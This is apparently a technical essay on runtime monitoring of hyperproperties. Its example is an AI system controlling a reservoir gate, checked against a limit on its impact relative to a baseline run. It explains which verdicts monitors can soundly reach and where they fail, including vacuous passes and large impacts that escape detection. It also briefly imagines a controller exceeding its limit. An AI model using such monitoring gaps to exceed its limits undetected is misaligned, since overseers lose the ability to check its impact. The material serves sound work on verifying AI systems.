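The labels make F non-reflexive, because an entry with the action label lacks the baseline label and so fails F when compared with itself. Stucki and colleagues observe that distinguishing the two runs makes any such condition non-reflexive. The labels keep form B from being trivially true, but by making F non-reflexive they also make the result of the first half of the theorem's test unfavorable to the monitor.

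F is also serial. Any action entry can be matched with an entry that has the baseline label and the same starting state, inputs and level, since the distance between their levels is zero and therefore within ε. F places no condition on baseline entries, so any entry matches them. Form B is therefore non-monitorable.

Form B remains non-monitorable even if every run must keep its label and its recorded starting state. The proof violates the requirement by writing the same entry into every run, which puts an action entry at the end of a baseline run, but no real log changes its label halfway. With labels and starting states fixed, any observation can still be extended to satisfy form B by adding baseline partners, which is why form B is a hyperliveness requirement. To violate it, we can lengthen the runs to the same number of entries, then make the next hour dry in every baseline run and rainy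 in every action run, adding an action run if there is none. No action run then has a partner with the same weather.

This argument works for any ε, so changing the tolerance doesn't make form B easier to monitor. A larger archive doesn't help either. An operator with 10,000 recorded baseline days can't report a violation when an action run matches none of them, because day 10,001 might match. If every action run so far has a match, the operator still can't report satisfaction, because the next action run may not have one.

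The argument assumes that runs can always get longer. If every run stopped after 24 hourly readings and levels came in whole centimetres, the number of possible runs would be finite, and an archive with a partner for every possible action run would satisfy form B permanently. With 100 possible levels and a tolerance of 10 cm, five baseline levels are enough to cover any one reading, but covering all 24 readings requires 5²⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, baseline runs for each starting state and each pattern of weather. Most of these runs would be physically impossible, so nobody could record them.

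Monitors that rely on observed runs alone still face this obstacle. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) describe it for initial-state opacity, a security requirement that every run must look, to a user who sees only public information, like some run that starts in a public state. A monitor can neither refute nor confirm this requirement, because a later run may always provide a missing match for an earlier run or lack a match itself. Chalupa and colleagues conclude that requirements that mix universal and existential quantifiers over observed runs are generally not monitorable without further knowledge of the system. They add constructed runs to the observed ones, while the gray-box monitors of Stucki and colleagues use an approximate model of the system.

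Even one fact about the river can make Form B monitorable. Suppose hydrologists have established that the level never falls below 170 cm under the standard setting, and the designer adds this limit to F as a condition on baseline entries. With a tolerance of 10 cm, an action entry of 155 cm then has no match. F is therefore no longer serial, and a single reading of 155 cm refutes Form B.

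## Why a missing baseline run leaves the monitor without a verdict

Form A is monitorable because we can extend any observation with an action run and a baseline run that are too far apart. Chalupa and colleagues state that the textbook definition of monitorability sets no limits on such extensions. The next run to arrive on a test bench may well be a baseline run, but only action runs arrive at the reservoir, because the AI system controls the gate there every day.

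To find out which verdicts are possible when the baseline run is never observed, we restrict the observations to action-only logs, which are finite sets of finite runs that all have the action label. The requirement still concerns what the river would do under the standard gate setting, so a verdict must hold for every set of completed runs that extends the log, including sets with baseline runs.

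### Neither form gets a verdict from action runs alone

The following proof is original rather than a published result, but it uses only the standard definitions of permanent satisfaction and permanent violation.

An action-only log never permanently violates form A. If we continue every run in the log forever, in any way, and add no other runs, the resulting set contains no baseline run. It therefore has no pair whose distance could exceed ε, so form A holds vacuously.

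An action-only log never permanently satisfies form A either, because no observation does. Adding one baseline run to such a log is enough to violate form A if that run matches an action run but its level differs from the action run's by more than ε at some later entry.

Both steps work for an action-only log of any size. Waiting doesn't help, because a longer log will still be action-only.

The reservoir log that ends at 182 cm is the same whether the impact was 3 cm or 18 cm. Chalupa and colleagues define a monitor as a function from observations to verdicts, so it must give the same output in both cases. "Satisfied" would be wrong if the impact was 18 cm, and "violated" could be wrong if it was 3 cm. Chalupa and colleagues call a monitor sound if every verdict it gives is permanent, and complete if it never misses a permanent verdict. On action-only logs, a monitor for form A that never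 gives a verdict is both sound and complete, so no algorithm can do better.

A single recorded run can't refute form A even if every action run has at least one matching baseline run. This assumption is arguably realistic, since the river would have had some level under the standard setting, and it removes the vacuous case. But the matching baseline run could be identical to the recorded run except for its label, and the distance between them would then be zero throughout.

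Under this assumption, however, two action runs can sometimes refute form A. Suppose that on two days with the same starting state and the same weather, the AI system leaves the river at 160 cm and at 200 cm. No baseline level is within 10 cm of both, so a baseline run in that weather is too far from at least one of them. This method works whenever two matching action runs are more than 2ε apart, although it doesn't show which run was too far from the baseline. River conditions will hardly ever repeat so exactly, and the method would never catch the controller that always drains the river to 120 cm.

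Form B needs no new proof, because no observation lets a monitor reach a verdict on it even when any run, including the baseline, can be observed. For form A, the missing baseline rules out "violated", the only verdict a monitor could otherwise reach without a bound on the number of runs.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, found a related limit for security mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a policy. Such a mechanism has no information about "alternative possible executions", so it has to judge each execution by itself. Schneider concludes that any policy P it can enforce must have the form

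P(Π): for every execution σ in Π, P̂(σ),

where Π is the set of the program's executions and P̂ is a test on a single execution. In other words, the policy must be a trace property. A ban on information flow from a variable x to a variable y doesn't have this form, because whether information flows in one execution depends partly on the values that y takes in others. Form A doesn't have it either. Schneider adds that mechanisms said to prevent information flow really enforce a stricter policy that implies its absence. For the gate, a ban on leaving the standard setting would be such a policy, though it would defeat the purpose of having an AI system control the gate.

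### Software that treats the log as complete

Many monitoring programs would still give an answer. In *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021), Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner describe a monitor that stores the runs it receives and repeatedly checks the growing log against the formula. In the formula, "for all" and "there exists" then refer only to the runs in the log.

This kind of check always returns yes or no, even for formulas that mix the two quantifiers. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner prove that, for a fixed formula and a log stored as a tree, the working memory it needs grows only logarithmically with the size of the log, however often the quantifiers alternate. The software therefore handles form B without any technical difficulty that might alert the operator to a problem.

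The answer is correct for the logged runs. But with an action-only log, form A always passes and form B always fails:

| Evening level in the log | Evening level under the standard setting | Actual impact | Form A checked on the log | Form B checked on the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 182 cm | 182 cm | 0 cm | passes | fails |
| 182 cm | 185 cm | 3 cm | passes | fails |
| 182 cm | 200 cm | 18 cm | passes | fails |
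| 120 cm | 200 cm | 80 cm | passes | fails |

The algorithms of Finkbeiner and colleagues also return "satisfied" if the input ends without a violation. For form A and an action-only log, they return it because there are no pairs to check. An operator could easily mistake this output for a finding that the impact stayed below 10 cm.

To expose a vacuous pass, one can rerun the check with a tolerance of −1 cm, which no pair of runs can meet. If form A still passes, the program never compared an action run with a matching baseline run. Printing the number of matched pairs next to each result would be even better.

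The constant failure of form B is easier to notice, but an operator may respond with a bad fix and remove the labels to stop the alarms. Form B will then pass every day, because each run serves as its own partner.

### Late runs, unexecuted runs and excluded runs

Whether a missing run can still be obtained depends on why it is missing, but the textbook definition treats every missing run as one that may still arrive.

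Some missing runs are observed later. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner describe a leak that Bonakdarpour noticed in EDAS, a website for managing conference papers. A table listed an author's papers, and a separate execution of the same code generated each row. Two papers had the official status "pending", but the conference session column read "not yet assigned" for one and was empty for the other. Among papers with published decisions, an accepted one had "not yet assigned" in that column and a rejected one had nothing. The author could therefore infer both pending decisions. One row alone would have revealed nothing, but the author could get the rows needed for comparison by submitting more papers.

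Other runs could be executed but never are. Chalupa and colleagues point out that a monitor for observational determinism may wait forever for the run that would expose a leak. They therefore extend the specification with a function that constructs runs. One such function tests a copy of the program with the current public input and every possible secret. The same approach applies to linearizability, which requires the overlapping operations of a concurrent program to be equivalent to some sequence in which they are carried out one at a time. The program need never produce that sequence, since the monitor can construct it from the rules for the operations.

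The baseline run at the reservoir is missing for a stronger reason. This morning, the operator could still have left the gate at the standard setting all day. When the AI system moved the gate, it made a comparison with today's baseline run necessary, but it also made that run impossible.

Statisticians know this as the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name from Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Holland considers a unit u, such as a patient or a plot of land, that can receive either a treatment t or a control c. Yₜ(u) is the outcome that we would observe under the treatment, and Y꜀(u) is the outcome that we would observe under the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is

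Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u).

We can observe only one of these two outcomes for the same unit, so we can never observe the effect. In Holland's example, a fourth grader spends a year in either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one, and we can learn the child's test score after only one of them. For the reservoir, the unit is the river on this day, the treatment is operation by the AI system, and the control is the standard gate setting. The effect on the evening level is 182 cm minus the level under the standard setting, which nobody can measure. The textbook section *8.2 Problem of causal inference* describes this as a missing data problem in which we lack at least half of the information needed to calculate an individual effect.

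Holland stresses the word "observe" because we can still learn about Y꜀(u), but only through assumptions that are usually untestable. He distinguishes a "scientific" solution, which relies on two situations being alike, from a "statistical" one, which relies on averages.

### Why yesterday's log is not today's baseline

The simplest version of the scientific solution would be to leave the gate at the standard setting for one day and use that day's log as the baseline for the next. Holland names two assumptions that would justify this. Temporal stability means that the outcome under the control doesn't depend on when one applies the control. Causal transience means that applying the control and measuring the outcome don't affect a later measurement. Both are plausible for a light switch. Someone who sees a room dark with the switch off and bright with it on can reasonably conclude that the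 switch made the difference, unless the light has been flickering by itself.

A river meets neither assumption. Suppose it rained yesterday, and the level stayed at 200 cm under the standard setting. Today is dry, and the level would have fallen to 185 cm under the same setting. The AI system leaves it at 182 cm. That is 18 cm below yesterday's level, but the AI system caused only 3 cm of the difference. Causal transience also fails because the water released yesterday is no longer in the reservoir this morning.

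The matching condition prevents this false alarm, since yesterday's run had different outside inputs. But form A then gives no useful result about today's impact, because its limit stops applying as soon as the rainfall differs. If the amounts of stored water differ, the two runs don't even start in the same state.

The operator could search the archive for a more similar day, or allow a larger difference in rainfall. A day with the same starting state and 1 mm more rain might be a good guide. But using it as the baseline assumes that 1 mm of rain changes the level by much less than 10 cm, and the operator can't be sure of that from the two logs.

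A neighbouring river with its gate at the standard setting would have nearly the same weather today. Using its level as the baseline requires what Holland calls unit homogeneity, the assumption that two units respond identically to the same treatment. Laboratory scientists make this assumption plausible by preparing their samples to look alike in every relevant respect, but as Holland says, this can't prove it. It is much harder to make two valleys alike. Copies of a computer program can come closer, which is why forked environments can sometimes provide a real baseline run.

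The statistical solution compares averages over many days instead of matching individual days. Each morning the operator tosses a coin to decide whether the AI system or the standard setting controls the gate. After enough days, the difference between the two groups' average evening levels is a good estimate of the AI system's average effect, provided that one day's gate setting has little influence on later days. Without the coin toss, the groups would differ in other ways. If the AI system took over only on dry days, for example, the lower levels on those days would partly reflect the weather.

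An average effect doesn't show whether the limit was met on any one day. If the AI system lowers the river by 18 cm on dry days and raises it by 14 cm on equally common wet days, its average effect is −2 cm, although it exceeds the 10 cm limit every day. Holland notes that when effects vary greatly between units (here, days), the average may be irrelevant to the unit of interest. It applies to each unit only if the effect is constant. The operator can partly check this by calculating separate averages for dry and wet days. Different averages would disprove a constant effect, but similar ones would only make it plausible.

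### What a known range can settle

A single reading can refute form A if the baseline level is known to lie within a certain range, just as a single reading can refute form B if the baseline level has a known lower limit. Suppose hydrologists can guarantee that today's evening level would have been between 178 and 205 cm under the standard setting. If the log shows 165 cm, the AI system has violated the requirement, because even the closest possible baseline level is 13 cm away. The monitor can report this violation without knowing the exact baseline level.

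In gray-box monitoring, as Stucki and colleagues define it, a verdict has to hold only for extensions of the observation that the system can produce. The hydrologists' guarantee rules out both extensions that kept form A from being violated. A set without any baseline run is impossible because the river would have had some level, and an exact copy of the action run is impossible because it would put the baseline level at 165 cm, outside the range. Every remaining extension violates form A.

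In general, suppose that the baseline level at some moment must lie between a and b, and that the log shows a level r. Then:

- The impact certainly exceeds the tolerance if r < a − ε or r > b + ε.
- The impact is certainly within the tolerance if b − ε ≤ r ≤ a + ε.

For the reservoir, the first line gives a violation if r is below 168 cm or above 215 cm. The second line requires r to be at least 195 cm and at most 188 cm, which is impossible. A recorded level can be within ε of both ends of the range only if the range is no wider than 2ε. Here the range is 27 cm wide and 2ε is 20 cm, so no reading can prove that the impact was within the limit. The reading of 182 cm doesn't prove a violation either, so the monitor has no verdict.

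A narrower range would allow both conclusions. If the baseline level had to be between 180 and 194 cm, any reading from 184 to 190 cm would be within 10 cm of every possible baseline. But this would clear only the evening reading, and clearing the whole day requires a range for every hour.

With the wider range, the monitor checks a trace property, namely that the evening level stays between 168 and 215 cm. Stucki and colleagues similarly do not regard conditions that one run can falsify as proper hyperproperties. The range check catches only large effects. If the baseline level was 205 cm, the AI system could lower the river to 168 cm, an impact of 37 cm, without triggering a report. In general, an impact of up to (b − a) + ε can escape detection.

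The range also has to be guaranteed. If 178 and 205 cm are only the lowest and highest evening levels in 30 years of records under the standard setting, a reading of 165 cm is strong evidence of a violation but not proof, because today might have been the driest day yet. Physical limits, such as the smallest flow that the standard gate opening can let through, are firmer, but limits that hold in all weather tend to be far apart. Today's measured rain and inflow would rule out much of the range, but using them requires a way to calculate how the river responds at the standard setting.

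## Letting a model supply the baseline run: which verdicts are sound

A hydrological model can calculate how the river would have responded to today's rain and inflow at the standard gate setting. Doing this calculation while the AI system operates is called baseline simulation. The monitor can then compare the action run with a simulated run, but the simulated run may not be a true baseline run. Which verdicts are sound depends on how the simulated runs relate to the true baseline runs, and on whether the requirement is form A (close to every matching baseline run) or form B (close to at least one).

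### From the log to a verdict

For the reservoir, the procedure has five steps:

1. Log the outside inputs. Gauges record rain and inflow every hour.
2. Take the state at the branching point, which is the moment when the action run and the baseline run separate. For a day's operation this is the first log entry, with the stored water, the gate position and the downstream level.
3. Run the model from that state under the default. The model receives the logged rain and inflow, but its gate stays at the standard setting.
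4. Collect the results as a set of possible baseline runs.
5. Compare the recorded run with this set, and report satisfied, violated or no verdict.

Step 3 gives the simulated run today's weather, so its outside inputs never differ from those of the action run. The limit in form A therefore applies all day, which it didn't when the operator used yesterday's log as the baseline. The AI system can influence how much water the town's waterworks pump, so the model has to calculate that amount from the simulated level instead of copying it from the log.

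Step 4 produces a set because the operator doesn't know everything that affects the river. Suppose nobody measures how wet the soil upstream is. If hydrologists can prove that wetter soil always means a higher river level, the true baseline level at every hour lies between the results of two simulations, one with the driest possible soil and one with the wettest. Without such a proof, even a thousand simulations with randomly chosen soil values don't guarantee that the true level lies between the lowest and highest results.

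This procedure closely resembles secure multi-execution, a method from computer security. As Chalupa and colleagues describe it, the method re-runs a program on the public inputs of an observed run, replaces the secret inputs with default values, and compares the public outputs of the two runs. The default values correspond to the standard gate setting. But secure multi-execution actually runs the program a second time, whereas the river's second run exists only in the model.

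### Gray-box monitoring

*Gray-box monitoring of hyperproperties with an application to privacy* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) classifies monitors by the information they have about the system. A black-box monitor has none and must treat every conceivable continuation as possible. A white-box monitor has the exact set of runs the system can produce. A gray-box monitor has an approximate set, for example from a model. The real execution supplies the run for the outer quantifier of the formula, and the model supplies the runs for the inner one. In forms A and B, the recorded action run therefore stands for π and the simulated baseline runs stand for π′.

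Stucki and colleagues prove that a requirement monitorable for some set of possible behaviours is also monitorable for any smaller set, so learning more about the system never makes a monitorable requirement unmonitorable. But the monitor must also be able to compute the answer, which isn't always possible. Their example is a deterministic Turing machine (an idealised computer) with a known input, and the question is whether it writes the symbol 1 infinitely often. The machine has only one possible run, so the answer is fixed from the start, yet no program can work it out for every such machine. A 24-hour limit on water levels avoids this difficulty because the simulation only has to cover 24 hours.

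Stucki and colleagues built a gray-box monitor called Minion for distributed data minimality, a privacy requirement that a program collect only distinctions that can affect its output. For any two different values of one input, some choice of the other inputs must make the outputs differ. Their example is a toll road whose fee depends on the number of passengers and on the hours when a vehicle passes three stations. In two recorded trips, vehicles pass the first station at hour 20 and at hour 2. Both hours have the night rate, so replacing one with the other never changes the fee, whatever the other inputs are. The station should therefore have recorded only that it was night.

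The log can't establish this, because an unrecorded trip might still reveal a difference between the two hours. Minion therefore derives a logical description of the fee program from its source code and uses an automatic solver to check whether such a trip exists. If the solver proves that none does, Minion reports a violation. If the solver finds one or can't decide, Minion gives no verdict. Minion never reports satisfaction, because there are infinitely many possible inputs and the next two trips may contain an unnecessary distinction.

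In tests on four Java methods with 100 random runs each, Minion found violations in an average of 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, after an initial code analysis that took 2 to 31 seconds. It gave no verdict when a preprocessor had already removed the unnecessary distinctions from the inputs.

Before calling the solver, the monitor that Stucki and colleagues define checks whether every recorded output is the one the program would give for the recorded inputs. If one isn't, the monitor gives no verdict. The reservoir operator can make a similar check by running the model a second time with the AI system's actual gate movements. If the recorded 182 cm isn't among the results, the model is wrong about this day, but even if it is, the model may still be wrong about the standard setting.

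If a model includes too many runs, Minion can miss a violation. For example, a program that divides 100 by 3 by repeatedly subtracting 3 needs 33 loop iterations. If Minion analyses only the first ten, its model doesn't determine the result of longer runs, so it allows outputs that the program can't produce. One of these outputs may appear to show the required difference, and Minion then misses the violation. The extra runs don't make Minion report false violations, because they only make it harder to prove that no suitable run exists. They would have a different effect for a requirement of form A.

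### Observed and constructed runs in one formula

Chalupa and colleagues write the difference between real and simulated runs into the formula itself. An observing quantifier ranges over runs that the system produces. A generating quantifier ranges over runs that a generator constructs, where a generator is a function that takes observed runs and returns a set of other runs. If baseline(π) is the set of runs that the simulator returns for the action run π, the two forms become:

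Form A requires that, for every observed action run π and every π′ in baseline(π), the distance between π and π′ is at most ε for as long as their outside inputs have agreed.

Form B requires that, for every observed action run π, some run π′ in baseline(π) has the same outside inputs as π and stays at a distance of at most ε from it throughout.

The monitor works through such a formula from left to right. It takes each recorded run in turn, calls the generator, and passes the recorded run and the constructed ones to an ordinary monitor for hyperproperties. A generator must also be monotonic, meaning a longer log may lengthen the constructed runs or add new ones but must not remove any. A simulator that corrects this morning's baseline levels in the afternoon breaks this rule.

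The rewritten formula is only useful if its result carries over to the original one, which is about true baseline runs. Chalupa and colleagues prove that satisfaction carries over under two conditions:

- Behind "for all", the generator must be an over-approximation, a set that contains every true run. Otherwise the monitor might never check the one true run that breaks the limit.
- Behind "there exists", the generator must be an under-approximation, a set that contains only true runs. Otherwise the partner that the monitor finds might be a run that could never happen.

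Taken literally, their definition of an over-approximation requires the generator's output to include every run of the system, whatever run it receives. For the river, that means baseline runs in all kinds of weather. A second theorem needs only a weaker condition, that each true run has a constructed counterpart such that, if the counterpart satisfies the rest of the formula, the true run does too.

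This makes the reservoir simulator acceptable even though it uses only today's weather. The simulator can omit a baseline run whose weather differs from the start, because that run places no limit on today's action run. If the weather differs only from noon onwards, the limit applies only until noon, and a simulated run with the same levels until noon can stand in for the baseline run. The simulated runs can also omit anything the formula ignores, such as the water temperature.

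Both theorems carry over satisfaction only. To establish a violation, the monitor has to confirm the negated formula, in which "for all" and "there exists" change places. Chalupa and colleagues demonstrate this with initial-state opacity, the rule that every run must look, from its public outputs, like some run with a public starting state. The negation is:

There is an observed run π such that every run in public(π) with a public starting state has different public outputs from π.

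Here public(π) is a generator that over-approximates the runs with public starting states. If the monitor finds such a π, it has already ruled out every candidate, so no true run can be the missing partner. The original formula was non-monitorable because the monitor had to wait for future runs, which is not necessary here.

### Which kind of set supports which verdict

The same reasoning gives the rules for forms A and B. In the table, "close" means within ε of the recorded run at every moment so far, and "far" means more than ε away at some moment. All simulated runs use the recorded outside inputs.

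| Requirement | Over-approximation (contains every true baseline run) | Under-approximation (contains only true baseline runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Form A: close to every baseline run | Satisfied if every simulated run is close | Violated if at least one simulated run is far |
| Form B: close to some baseline run | Violated if every simulated run is far | Satisfied if at least one simulated run is close |
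| Either form, if at least one baseline run exists | Satisfied if every simulated run is close, violated if every simulated run is far | No additional verdict |

Stucki and colleagues give the general principle that, for a "for all" quantifier, over-approximations can soundly establish satisfaction and under-approximations can soundly establish violation. The reverse holds for "there exists".

The last row follows because the over-approximation contains the true baseline run. If every run in the set is far from the recorded one, so is the true one, and both form A and form B are violated. For form A, this assumes that a baseline run exists, which is a safe assumption for the river. An over-approximation can therefore support both verdicts on both forms, provided that the limit is met for every run in the set or for none.

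When the possible baselines give different results, the verdict depends on whether the model's set is an under-approximation or an over-approximation. Suppose the monitor checks only the evening reading, which is 182 cm, and the model gives two possible baseline levels, 188 cm and 200 cm. If the two levels are an under-approximation, both could really have occurred, so the 18 cm difference from 200 cm violates form A and the 6 cm difference from 188 cm satisfies form B. If they are an over-approximation, only one of them may be possible, and the monitor can't determine which, so it has no verdict on either form. The numbers are the same in both cases, so an operator can't interpret them without knowing which kind of set the model produces.

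For a river, an over-approximation is usually the more realistic aim, because hydrologists can widen the range of soil values until it certainly includes the true one. An under-approximation requires every simulated run to be exactly right, which is hard to guarantee for a physical system. This is much easier to guarantee for software, because running the program again produces a true run.

### Evidence from software

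The experiments of Chalupa and colleagues show what a monitor can achieve with constructed runs and what happens when it uses the wrong kind of set. One experiment tests observational determinism on a simulated robot that moves across a 10 × 10 grid. The robot receives a secret target cell and a public list of areas to pass through, and an observer can see only which area it is in at each step. If two runs with the same public list show different sequences of areas, the robot leaks information about its target.

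A monitor without a generator had to wait until two such runs occurred, which could take hundreds of runs. With lists of more than nine areas, it never found a leak before it stopped at 2,048 runs. A second monitor had a generator that sampled further runs with the same public list, and it typically detected the leak after observing one or two runs. Observational determinism, like form A, has only "for all" quantifiers, so a sound violation verdict requires an under-approximation. The sampled runs provide one as long as the robot could really produce each of them.

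Another experiment uses generalised non-interference, which requires that for any two runs there exists a third with the public behaviour of the first and the secret inputs of the second. The researchers tested 30 programs in C or C++, with 200 observed runs of each. The monitor without a generator searched for the third run among the observed ones and reported a violation if it found none. For at least seven programs, it reported a violation where the monitor with a generator found that the requirement held.

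These false alarms are expected from the table. The observed runs are all true runs but don't include every true run, so they under-approximate the set of true runs. Showing that a "there exists" requirement is violated requires an over-approximation.

The better monitor searched the program's possible execution paths for the third run. Any run it finds this way is genuine, so the requirement holds for the two observed runs. If it finds none, that proves a violation only if the search covered every path.

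Constructing runs can be slow. To check linearizability (whether overlapping operations are equivalent to some sequential order), one generator searches for such an order by brute force. With two threads adding numbers to a queue and two removing them, a run of 800 events took about 2 seconds, a run of 2,400 took about 25 seconds, and a run of 3,200 exceeded the 30-second time limit. Speed also depends on the generator's design. In a test of opacity, a generator that returned a single suitable partner was much faster than one that returned every run with the same public observations.

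The experiments measured how many runs and how much computing time the monitors needed and, in the non-interference test, how the verdicts differed. They didn't test the monitors with an inaccurate generator. A generator for a program can execute or analyse the code the system runs, but a river model only approximates the river. The leak detector's speed is therefore no evidence that a simulated river level is accurate enough for a verdict.

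### Why a single best guess supports no verdict

A model most often outputs a single run, its best guess. Suppose the best guess for the evening level under the standard setting is 188 cm, and the logged level is 182 cm. The estimated impact of 6 cm is within the limit, but it does not establish that the requirement is satisfied, because the best guess may be wrong.

But if the true baseline level was 195 cm, the impact was 13 cm and the report is wrong. A best guess can also cause a false alarm. A guess of 193 cm gives an estimated impact of 11 cm, but if the true level was 190 cm, the impact was only 8 cm.

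The best guess, treated as a set with one member, is not an over-approximation, because it may not contain the true baseline run. It isn't an under-approximation either, because its only member may be a run that could never have occurred. No cell in the table applies, so a best guess without an error bound supports no sound verdict. A model that is exactly right would be an exception, because its single run would be the true baseline run, making the set both an over-approximation and an under-approximation.

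A best guess can still be useful as an estimate. An operator might reasonably investigate a day with an estimated impact of 80 cm, even without a verdict.

### The interval monitor

An error bound δ, a guaranteed limit on the distance between the simulated and the true baseline run, turns the best guess into an over-approximation. We take δ as given for now, although establishing it is the hardest part in practice. We also assume that the default and the outside inputs determine a single baseline run, so Forms A and B agree and one monitor is enough for both.

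Let r be the recorded level at some moment and m the simulated baseline level. The true baseline level must lie between m − δ and m + δ, so the rules for a known range apply. In terms of the estimated impact |r − m|, which is off by at most δ, they become:

- Report satisfied if |r − m| + δ ≤ ε, because even the largest possible impact is within the limit.
- Report violated if |r − m| − δ > ε, because even the smallest possible impact exceeds it.
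- Otherwise give no verdict.

For a recorded level of 182 cm and a tolerance of 10 cm, three cases illustrate the rules:

| Simulated baseline | δ | Estimated impact | Possible true impact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 188 cm | 3 cm | 6 cm | 3 to 9 cm | satisfied |
| 188 cm | 5 cm | 6 cm | 1 to 11 cm | no verdict |
| 200 cm | 5 cm | 18 cm | 13 to 23 cm | violated |

The first two cases have the same log and the same simulation. They differ only in the error bound, which determines whether the monitor can clear the reading.

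To judge a whole day, the monitor applies the rules to every hourly reading. The day is violated if any reading is violated, and satisfied only if every reading is satisfied. If any reading has no verdict, the day can end only as violated or without a verdict, unless someone later finds a smaller error bound.

Checking each hour separately can miss violations that comparing whole runs would find. Suppose the recorded level is 188 cm all day and only two baseline runs are possible. In one, the level is 200 cm at noon and 188 cm in the evening, and in the other it is 188 cm at noon and 200 cm in the evening. Each differs from the recorded run by 12 cm at one of the two readings, so the limit was broken whichever is the true baseline. But an hourly monitor has only the range from 188 to 200 cm at both times, which is m = 194 cm with δ = 6 cm. The possible impact at each reading is then 0 to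 12 cm, so the monitor can't reach a verdict. If the model can produce a complete set of whole runs, the monitor should therefore compare whole runs. Doing so makes no difference to the verdict "satisfied" when the hourly ranges are as narrow as the runs allow, because every run stays within the limit of the recorded level all day exactly when both ends of the range do so at every hour.

### What a verdict covers

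A verdict from the interval monitor covers the current run only up to the latest reading. If the verdict is "satisfied" for every reading up to noon, the AI system has kept within the limit so far, but it may already have released water that will reach the downstream gauge at three o'clock. A violation can settle the verdict for the whole day early, but the monitor can confirm that the requirement was satisfied only after 24 hours.

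Forms A and B apply to all action runs, so one violated day shows that the AI system doesn't meet the requirement, but a year of satisfied days doesn't show that it does. The simulator can construct the missing baseline runs, but it can't show what the AI system will do in future action runs. Chalupa and colleagues prove that adding generators can't make satisfied days sufficient.

Every verdict is also conditional on the model. If a landslide narrows the river channel overnight and the model still uses the old channel, the true baseline run may lie outside the simulated range, and the verdict may be wrong even though the subtraction is correct. A careful report would therefore state the condition with the verdict, for example "violated, provided that the baseline level was within 5 cm of 200 cm".

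The operator should also keep the logged inputs, the starting state and the version of the model, because they may have to withdraw a conditional verdict. Suppose hydrologists later discover that the error bound in the third case should have been 9 cm instead of 5 cm. The smallest possible impact then drops from 13 cm to 9 cm, and the verdict changes from violated to no verdict, although the log is the same.

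## When chance enters: which baseline run is the right one

The interval monitor is based on the assumption that the default and the recorded outside inputs determine a single baseline run. Suppose that a stretch of riverbank may also collapse during the day, partly because of cracks in the soil that nobody can measure. Hydrologists know that on a day with today's starting state and weather, the probability of collapse is exactly 0.3, whether the AI system controls the gate or the gate stays at the standard setting. Today the AI system controlled the gate and the bank collapsed. The operator wants to know whether it would also have collapsed if the gate had stayed at the standard setting.

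Even a perfect model of the river can't determine which baseline run is the right one. It gives a distribution of runs for each way of controlling the gate, but it doesn't match individual runs in one distribution with runs in the other. If the operator simulates the standard setting ten times with fresh random numbers, the bank collapses in about three of the runs, and nothing shows which of the ten corresponds to today's log.

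### What tends to happen and what would have happened

"Without the AI system" can be read as an interventional or a counterfactual question. The interventional question is what tends to happen under the default, where the bank collapses on 30% of such days. The counterfactual question is what would have happened this time, given that the bank did collapse. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) calls the first forward-looking and the second retrospective. Its example of the second is medical malpractice, where a claimant has to show that proper care would have prevented the injury.

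In forms A and B, the meaning of the requirement depends on the matching condition. If the list of outside inputs includes the cracks in the soil, exactly one baseline run matches today's run and the requirement is counterfactual, but the monitor can't identify that baseline run. If the list omits the cracks, every baseline run with today's weather matches. Form A is then impossible to meet, because some action runs have a collapse and some matching baseline runs don't. Form B is too easy to meet, because whether the bank collapses or stays intact, some matching baseline run has the same outcome.

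Rain is also random, but it causes no such difficulty because the gauges record it and the baseline simulation uses the recorded values. The two questions differ only because some chance events go unrecorded, so a sensor that measured the cracks would help more than a better estimate of the 0.3.

### How much the two probabilities leave open

Let b be the probability that the bank collapses with the AI system but would stay intact under the standard setting. The two known probabilities then determine everything else:

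| | Collapses under the standard setting | Stays intact under the standard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Collapses with the AI system | 0.3 − b | b |
| Stays intact with the AI system | b | 0.7 − b |

The first row and the first column must each add up to 0.3, and no entry can be negative, so b can be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. A collapse with the AI system in control has probability 0.3. If the operator observes one, the chance that the AI system made the difference is therefore b/0.3, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

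Both extremes are physically conceivable. The bank may collapse whenever the cracks are deep, whatever the gate does, in which case b is 0. Or the AI system may keep the river low while the standard setting keeps it high. Some cracks make the bank slump when the water no longer supports it, while others make it give way when the water rises. If each kind occurs on 30% of days and the two never occur together, b is 0.3. Every collapse under the AI system would then have been avoided under the standard setting, and the AI system would have prevented just as many collapses as it caused.

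If the two outcomes were independent, b would be 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the AI system would have made the difference in 70% of the observed collapses. Drawing fresh random numbers to simulate the baseline run implicitly assumes this independence.

For general probabilities p with the AI system and q under the default, the same table gives:

max(0, p − q) ≤ b ≤ min(p, 1 − q).

Dividing by p gives the bounds for an observed collapse. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive these bounds and show that they cannot be tightened without stronger assumptions. The bounds for an observed collapse also require no confounding. For example, the AI system must not take control mainly on days when the bank is already weak.

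A higher risk under the AI system makes the bounds more useful. If q were 0.1 instead of 0.3, b would be at least 0.2, and the AI system would have made the difference in at least two thirds of the observed collapses. As Tian and Pearl note, courts have often treated a doubling of the risk as the threshold for legal responsibility. A doubling guarantees that the probability that the system made the difference is at least one half, but the probability can also exceed one half when the increase is smaller.

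The common assumption of monotonicity, also called "no prevention", removes the range. Under this assumption, the AI system never prevents a collapse that would have happened under the standard setting. The lower-left entry of the table is then 0, so b is also 0, and no observed collapse was due to the AI system. Tian and Pearl give a test that can refute monotonicity by comparing experimental with observational data. But the test compares only overall frequencies, so it does not refute monotonicity for the bank with two kinds of cracks, where every frequency is 0.3.

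Partial knowledge of causes can narrow the bounds, so that not everything has to be settled by assumption. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) excludes joint distributions that contradict what is known of the causal structure. Suppose inspectors find that the bank always collapses when the soil is waterlogged, under either setting, and never otherwise. The lower and upper bounds are then both 0 on waterlogged days and on other days, although the overall probability of collapse is still 0.3 under each setting.

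### How a structural causal model picks an answer

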